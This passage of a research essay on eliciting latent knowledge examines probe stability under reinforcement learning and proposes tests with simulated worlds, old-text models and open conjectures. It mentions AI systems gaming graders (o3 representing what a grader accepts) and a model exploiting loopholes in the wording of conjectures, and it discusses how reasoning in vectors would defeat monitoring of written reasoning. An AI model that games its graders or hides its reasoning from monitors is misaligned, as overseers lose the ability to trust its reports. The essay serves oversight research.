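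Nonsense in the text may not play any part in the model's reasoning. In another experiment described in *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, researchers made a small model's choice of words more random during training. The model began to scatter unrelated words through its solutions, but it still wrote the steps it needed in plain language and seemed to have learned to ignore the rest. Legible text may not show how a model reasons, either. Pavel Izmailov, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write reasoning that reflects how they reach their answers.

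### Reasoning in vectors

A model could also stop using words for its intermediate steps. Normally, a language model turns its final activations into a choice of one word or part of a word, and reads that choice back in before continuing. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a small model to skip this step and feed the activations back in directly. This worked better than written reasoning on a test of logical search but worse on school maths problems. Some of the activations appeared to represent several possible next steps at once.

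One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A model that reasons in vectors can therefore pass far more information from one step to the next, without having to put it into words. The usual divergence penalty compares word probabilities, so it would apply only to the text the model eventually writes and wouldn't prevent drift in these steps.

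This would be a serious loss for anyone who monitors written reasoning. It matters less directly for ELK, because a reporter reads activations anyway, and a model first trained on human text may still represent a diamond along a simple direction. But written reasoning makes a model regularly put its conclusions into human words. If that helps keep its internal concepts close to ours, longer chains of vectors would let them drift further.

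### How much changes inside the network

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the parameters of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Training changed only about 5% to 30% of each model's parameters. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, more than 8,000 training steps changed 14%. Models trained without a divergence penalty also had few changed parameters, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

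Rounding explains some of why so many parameters appear unchanged. Developers usually store parameters in a 16-bit format that can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the parameter's own size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that most individual updates are too small to register, although they can build up over many steps in a more precise copy of the parameters. Using a method that accounts for the format, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore changed fewer parameters, but the share it changed was as high as 64%, which isn't small.

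More than 90 billion of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters changed, or 14 per cent, and in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, the changes reached nearly every layer. We can't tell from the number of changed parameters whether concepts have drifted, because changing the few that connect a feature to the rest of a network could alter its role completely, and tiny changes to every parameter could leave that role intact.

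In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at features instead. They saved 13 versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 600 steps of training on maths, and trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all of them. Each feature therefore had the same direction in every version, so they could track how strongly it was active.

The changes were gradual and mostly affected about ten features near the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around an answer. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The model had mostly learned to put answers it could already find into the required format. Another 2,000 steps improved its reasoning, raising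 the share correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Their autoencoder left slightly more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, both before and after training. The unexplained part could include new concepts, though many of them would probably have made the fit noticeably worse.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, using two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for several models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. For every feature they calculated

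length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

where "length" is the size of the feature's direction. A feature found only in the tuned model scores 1, and one that is equally strong in both scores 0.5.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed fewer of them. It also did less damage to other abilities. The larger model's score on a test of common sense went from 77.6% to 76.1% after reinforcement learning, but fell to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning on maths preserves most of a model's existing features and abilities. However, if training changed a feature's direction but not its length, the feature would still score 0.5, even though a probe fitted to the old direction might fail.

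### Do old probes still work?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this more directly. He trained linear probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a distilled version. The distilled version was made by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek curated with its reasoning model R1.

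The direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test. A probe measures only how far an activation lies along the probe's direction. If the direction separating the two groups turns by 30° and nothing else changes, the separation that the probe measures falls to cos 30°, or about 87%, of its original size. In the distilled models, the measured separation was between 88% and 98% of its original size, so part of the turn was probably in directions that the probes don't measure.

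The probes' errors also carried over to the distilled models. On a second set of requests, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, and on the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68%. They were partly detecting the appearance of harm, much as a reporter might detect only that the footage looks normal. Stable performance across versions of a model doesn't show that a probe is reading the right concept.

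These successors had learned mainly from examples, though the chat versions of Llama had also undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because those available had barely changed. The activations for a given prompt before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, or an angle of at most about one degree. A probe would almost certainly still work after so small a change, so testing it would have shown nothing about heavier training.

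*Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows that probes can work on a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning. Probes trained on DeepSeek-R1's activations for one multiple-choice exam were 67.8% accurate on a harder one, where guessing would give 25%. Extra training on 19 questions from the second exam made no difference. But the probes were trained and tested on the same version of the model, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning had moved the relevant directions.

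A model's answers can change a lot while its representations stay readable. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether statements, some containing "not", were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected this. Post-training made answers worse on average when models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes could still tell the texts apart. In the two models with versions saved after each stage, the change came from supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. But the results suggest that a reporter attached to the activations could be more stable than the model's own answers.

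### Sharper skills or new ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among things it can already do, it is unlikely to create many new concepts. The main evidence that reinforcement learning works this way comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts.

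Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving one and no chance of solving the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% of them on average and the base model 5%. With 64 attempts at each, the trained model solves 50% and the base model 96%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found this kind of reversal on several mathematical benchmarks. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds.

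Du and colleagues found something similar with 29 problems that a model solved only after training. The base model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of solutions a base model can reach. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that training mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, such as checking a result or backtracking.

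On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build complex lines of reasoning that the base model lacked, by improving simpler steps that the model can already sometimes perform. If a chain has ten steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step's chance to 95%, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that prolonged training could expand what models are able to solve. The dispute was still open in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

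Both sides could be right about different amounts of training and different tasks. But the dispute is mostly about how often models get correct answers, which is only indirect evidence about how they represent the world, so neither result would settle the question about concepts. The chain of ten steps gives a model an ability it effectively lacked, but every step may use familiar concepts. A base model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts may already be using a concept people don't have, and training would then make that concept more prominent without creating it.

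### How long today's results will last

Existing studies suggest that moderate reinforcement learning leaves most of a text-trained model's features in place. They don't rule out much larger changes under heavier training, because the feature comparisons used models of up to 7 billion parameters and the tasks were mainly maths. Maths also has a very large human literature. A model that learned by running a factory or a power grid would have fewer human explanations to draw on.

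Different kinds of drift would affect an ELK method differently. If the direction for "diamond in vault" moves, the translation is still 13 bits long, but an old reporter may fail until someone refits it. If the concept splits into many features, the translation gets longer, and a complexity penalty that once favoured the direct translator might favour the human simulator instead. A result obtained before the change would then be out of date, even if the experiment had been done correctly.

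Reinforcement learning could also make elicitation harder even if the model's concepts stay human-like. A model rewarded for satisfying a grader benefits from representing what the grader will accept, as o3 increasingly seemed to do. A reporter could then use that representation to predict the grader's verdict instead of reporting what the model knows.

Gradual drift would also be useful to researchers. They can take an ELK method that works on the first version of a model saved during training and try it on each later one, using fresh labels to check whether the concept is still there. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) makes a similar comparison during pretraining, using probes that predict how well a model will do on a task. One type of probe, trained after 200,000 steps, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. Another type fell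 from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions, so the choice of method made a large difference even though the model changed in the same way for both.

A series like this can test a method only as far as the model has drifted. If the last version's activations are still within about a degree of the first's, as in the models Tsatsos set aside, success across the whole series shows almost nothing about whether the method works on alien concepts. Researchers would need versions from much heavier training and a measure of drift that doesn't depend on the method they are testing.

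## How can an experiment test elicitation without relying on shared concepts?

How much a successful experiment should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the method was to succeed even if it doesn't work in general. Suppose a researcher gives a new elicitation method a 20% chance of working across ontologies, meaning on models with any kind of concepts. If it does, it will succeed on a text-trained model with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, it will still succeed with probability 0.7, because the model shares our concepts. After a success, the researcher should believe that the method works across ontologies with probability

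(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.19 / 0.75, or about 25%.

These numbers are invented, as are those for the other two tests in this table:

| Test | Chance of success if the method works across ontologies | Chance of success if it doesn't | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-trained model | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
| Model with a real ontology mismatch | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
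| Text-trained model with many misleading features | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |

One success on the model with a real mismatch raises the researcher's belief about as much as seven independent successes on text-trained models would. But successes on text-trained models aren't independent, because if shared concepts explain the first, they probably explain the next six too. A long run of good results on language models may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one good result.

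In the first row, a failure is much more informative than a success, which is a good reason to try methods on language models first. But that row covers the case where a method that works in general almost never fails on a language model. Text can create its own obstacles. For example, a method may pick up the opinions of the many speakers in the text instead of the truth. In the third row, such obstacles make even a good method fail 40% of the time, so a failure lowers the researcher's belief that the method works in general only from 20% to 17%.

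Whether a method's failure would carry over to another kind of network therefore depends on why it failed. Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested tracked whether a news comment was toxic even when the prompt asked about a different trait. A network that predicts camera footage might have no feature like toxicity for the methods to track by mistake. The methods also did worse when the training examples were badly unbalanced, for instance when nearly all the computer commands were safe. That weakness would probably carry over, because thefts from a vault are rare too.

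Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, describe another failure that seems specific to language models. They trained a linear probe to detect whether an answer was correct, using prompts that asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" Its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when they changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the question. A video predictor isn't asked questions, so a probe on its activations can't fail this way.

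### A world made of cells

In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues describe a test with a real mismatch, using the Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead.

The predictor in this example represents the world as cells. It starts with every history of the grid that obeys the rules, discards the ones that don't fit the observations, and makes predictions from the rest. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 × 1,000 block. They explain these counts with a short list of objects. One kind has size 5 and moves diagonally, another has size 4 and stays still, and they label anything confusing "active" or "stable".

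Suppose they ask how likely it is that an object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see and what they would infer from those counts.

A person's report can differ from the pattern that is actually there. In the Game of Life, the glider, its best-known moving pattern, always has five live cells, and so does the boat, which never moves. While either one is well inside a block, the block's count is 5. Someone who had only encountered gliders would report a glider in both cases, and so would a simulator of that person.

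The translator has to contain the pattern for each object. A glider fits in a 3 × 3 square, so nine bits can specify one of its shapes, but an object that fills a 100 × 100 square could take 10,000. A person's rule for the larger object, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", needn't be longer than the rule for the glider. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, while the simulator's grows more slowly. The same goes for computing time. An experimenter could therefore make the translator longer by choosing bigger objects.

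Christiano and colleagues described this only as a thought experiment. To run it, researchers would train a network to predict the counts and write a program that draws the same conclusions as the people. The program would label simple scenes to train a reporter, and the grid would supply the right answers for harder ones. The predictor is the weak point, because no real network could consider every history of a large grid, and one trained only on counts might learn concepts of objects much like the people's. The mismatch would then disappear, and the researchers might not notice.

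### Simulated worlds and limited observers

Other simulators and games have the same advantage, since the program can always record what really happened. Othello-GPT and AlphaZero show that models can learn to predict or play such games well without human text, and that probes can find familiar concepts in those models. But the labels for those probes came from programs with access to the whole board, while a test of ELK needs labels from an observer who can be fooled.

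For example, researchers could simulate a warehouse and train a network to predict the readings of a robot's distance sensors. A simulated observer would watch through one camera and say where a particular box is. The researchers would train a reporter on the observer's labels for scenes where nothing blocks the camera, then test it on scenes where someone has removed the box and put a picture of it in front of the lens.

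They would also need to check that the translation is hard but possible, which they could do by training extra reporters on correct labels for the blocked scenes. If a linear probe succeeds after a few dozen examples, the translation is short and the test is no harder than one on a language model. If even a large reporter fails after many examples, the predictor may not encode the box's location, in which case no elicitation method could have succeeded. The most useful cases are those in which a large reporter succeeds and small ones fail, although experiments on Othello-GPT showed that a linear probe can fail just because the translation involves a multiplication.

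The experimenter also chooses whether the network has to predict the observer as well as the sensors. If it does, a reporter can reuse the network's model of the observer, which makes the human simulator much simpler. Christiano and colleagues decided not to concentrate on this danger because, they argue, a reporter that was only prevented from reusing that model could still build its own simulator, which might be simpler than translating. That seems right in the worst case, but a method could also pass in a world without observers and fail once the network's model of an observer makes the simulator simpler. Both versions are easy to try in a simulated world.

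The main weakness of these worlds is that programmers built the objects into them. A physics simulator stores a box as a single object, so "box" is an unusually good concept for predicting what the simulator will do next. The Game of Life is better in this respect because its rules don't include gliders.

### Removing a concept from the training text

Researchers can also remove one concept from a language model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes medical content from pretraining text token by token. With this filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn to predict medical text.

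Training a model only on old text is a simpler way to withhold modern concepts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cutoff years from 1875 to 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), one of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its builders used conventional software to read the scanned pages because modern AI models sometimes insert present-day facts into old text. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute because it doesn't reliably remove what the model learned about later years.

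In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a model whose training text ends in the nineteenth century was asked about a computer, which that text never describes. The model described an enlarged lung. "Computation" appeared in the text mostly in actuarial tables and medical statistics about mortality, and this association seems to have led the model to describe a disease.

The model knew nothing about computers, so this isn't a failure of elicitation. In the hard cases of ELK, the predictor knows the fact but has no concept like ours for it. To reproduce that, the model would need a second stage of training to learn about the missing thing from data that doesn't include its name. For instance, researchers could train Talkie to predict the changing contents of a computer's memory, then train a reporter on a few labelled examples to report whether a program has crashed. The computer's logs would provide the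 right answers.

Researchers can't easily be sure that they have removed a concept from a model. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes an attempt to keep certain objects, such as zebras, out of the data used to connect a language model to images. The researchers removed every example whose text named the object and, because captions can be wrong, every example whose picture resembled it. The language model could still answer questions about zebras because it had learned about them earlier. The researchers warn that information about the objects may also have leaked into the data in ways they don't know about.

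A model may also be able to rebuild a missing concept from ones it has. A reader in 1913 had never seen an electronic computer but knew about machines and calculation, so "calculating machine" would be a fairly good translation. In *A Language Model from 1913*, the model TypewriterLM averages 1.235 bits per byte on text from before its cut-off and 1.604 on later text, only 30% more, so most of what it learned about language still applies. A model with one concept missing from an otherwise human ontology is very different from the "messy" mismatch that worries Christiano and colleagues most.

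In a related design, researchers hide the word from the reporter and leave the model's knowledge alone. *FlyAOC* (2026) tests AI agents that read papers about fruit-fly genes and record the findings in a standard vocabulary. In one version, the researchers hid some rare terms and let the agent describe what was missing in plain English. Another model matched 44 of the agent's 49 descriptions to some term in the full vocabulary, but only 6 to the exact term the researchers had hidden. Low scores in this kind of test don't necessarily mean that the concepts are alien, since the agent may have misread the papers or described the wrong finding.

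### Inventing words for what models learn

A model may also have concepts that people lack. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for such concepts. They note that chess players can discuss each other's games in few words because they share terms like "fork" and "pin", but they have no such terms for what AlphaZero knows.

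A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* uses a method called neologism learning, in which researchers give the model a new word and adjust only that word's embedding until requests containing the word produce answers like those in a set of examples.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this on a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with seven simple concepts such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the examples. The researchers then asked the model questions about each word and had a stronger model summarise its replies. Using the summary in place of the word closed 83% of the gap. But for answers that used the word "like" unusually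 often, the new word closed the whole gap and the summary closed only 32%.

Some of the model's explanations worked for reasons no English speaker would guess. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened another model's answers from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Such words, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, are a problem for any reporter that answers in English, because its words could match the model's concept closely and still mean something else to the reader. As *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges, nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

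Most of the concepts in these experiments have ordinary English names. The closest to an exception is "more probable according to Gemini", for which the right answers come from the probabilities of Gemini, a stronger model. The small model produced suitable answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. But this tested only whether the small model could write such answers, not whether it could explain the concept or recognise it in someone else's text.

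The method also runs in the wrong direction for ELK, because a reporter doesn't have to teach us the model's concepts. Researchers could reverse it by training a new word on scenes labelled "the diamond is safe" and then asking whether the word applies to a tampered scene. But the word might have come to mean that the diamond looks safe, which is the original problem.

### Repeating a test as the model changes

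If heavy reinforcement learning moves a model's concepts away from ours, the versions saved during training would show a growing mismatch. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the original probe's score fell on a reworded question, but a new probe trained on correct labels for that wording scored 0.805. The activations still contained the information, but the old probe was reading them badly. Researchers could make the same comparison on each saved version of a model by testing the old reporter and a new probe trained on correct labels. They would also rerun the elicitation method from scratch on each version, giving it only the labels it would have in real use.

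If only the old reporter gets worse, the concept has moved and refitting is enough. If the method also gets worse when rerun, but the probe trained on correct labels doesn't, then the method was relying on something that training has removed. This would be the most informative result. If all three get worse, the translation may have become longer or the model may have stopped representing the fact, and the researchers would have to try larger reporters to find out which.

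Jang and colleagues also repaired their probe without new labels. They recorded the activations for the same input under different instructions, found a few directions (typically about eight) along which the activations consistently differed, and made the probe ignore those directions. Its score rose to 0.802. One could try the same method with two versions of a model instead of two instructions. They didn't test this, and it would probably fail if the concept had moved into the directions the probe ignores.

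The right answers in such a series would come from ordinary test questions. This is convenient, but it limits what the series can test, because the concepts behind questions people often ask are useful for a model to keep. Other concepts might drift much further from human ones without affecting the results.

### Answers that no human had

So far, the correct answers have come from experimenters who know more than the simulated observer. Answers beyond all human knowledge would provide a stronger test. Burns argues in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* that a list of such answers would single out the direct translator. A human simulator could only guess at them. If each guess had a 50% chance of being right, it would match all 20 answers on a list about once in a million tries.

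The bit counts in the toy vault give a rough idea of how long the list would have to be. Suppose training minimises the number of bits needed to specify the reporter plus the number needed to correct its answers. A simulator that gives every answer a probability of 50% needs one bit of correction per question, while a translator that gives every correct answer a probability of 100% needs none. If the translator takes 40 bits to specify and the simulator takes 13, the translator has the lower total after 28 questions. If the translator takes 11,400 bits and the simulator takes 5,000, the list needs more than 6,400 questions.

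In 2026, AI systems began to produce many such answers. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them. Most had probably received little attention from mathematicians, but Adamczewski also lists better-known results from the same year, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with Claude Fable 5.

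The disproofs are especially useful because a human simulator would tend to get them wrong. People usually propose a conjecture because they expect it to be true, so the simulator would answer "true", which is correct for every conjecture that was later proved. In 2015, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that a certain sequence equals 1 only at its first, fourth and sixth terms, but a model showed that term 51,156 is also 1. A reporter would probably have to draw on more than human opinion to get many cases like this right.

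To use these labels, researchers would take a model whose training ended before anyone had settled the conjectures. They would train a reporter on mathematical statements that people could already judge, then test it on equal numbers of newly proved and newly disproved conjectures. A simulator that always output "true" would score 50%. Burns has suggested a simpler version, in which the prompt contains some very hard questions with their correct answers. He expects a good enough text predictor to continue the pattern by answering the next question correctly, if the answer is part of its latent knowledge.

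The model may not know the answer when it first reads a conjecture. Opus found its proofs by writing and testing them at length, and the share of conjectures that models solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Many of the answers may therefore have come from the search rather than from anything the model represented at the start. A reporter should be able to indicate when the model doesn't know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes with a third possible answer, "neither", for statements that a model's knowledge doesn't settle.

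The labels can also be wrong, because a computer checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. And they can go out of date. Later models may learn the answer from a published proof, so each label works only for models trained before its proof was published. But new labels should keep coming, since *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 conjectures that had no known proof in August 2026.

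Nobody seems to have published a test of a reporter on such labels. The closest work is by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), who asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it could settle, give its chance of success on each, and then try to settle them (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). Of the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, it settled 9, or about 10%, although its average forecast was 62%. In two further answers, it took advantage of conditions missing from the researchers' wording and didn't solve the intended problem.

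The forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were somewhat informative about which problems the model could solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. But the forecasts were about which conjectures the model could settle, not which were true, and Khaitan and colleagues relied on its stated forecasts without reading its activations.

Even a successful test of this kind would provide little evidence about alien concepts. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations on them, and the models learned about both from human writing. The models' knowledge goes beyond ours but uses the same concepts. Even if a model reaches a proof by a strange route, the reporter only has to answer whether the conjecture is true. It might do this with a feature for mathematical correctness unrelated to diamonds or cameras.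 It could do just as well by predicting the proof checker's verdict, but a vault has no equally reliable checker.

An experiment using the Game of Life could test a predictor with unfamiliar concepts on questions whose answers people don't know. Researchers could ask whether an arrangement of cells will produce a certain object within 10,000 steps. People who saw only the counts would have little chance of working this out, but a computer could find the answer by simulating the grid. The predictor would have learned from cells rather than text, and researchers could make the translation from its concepts to human ones longer by choosing larger objects.
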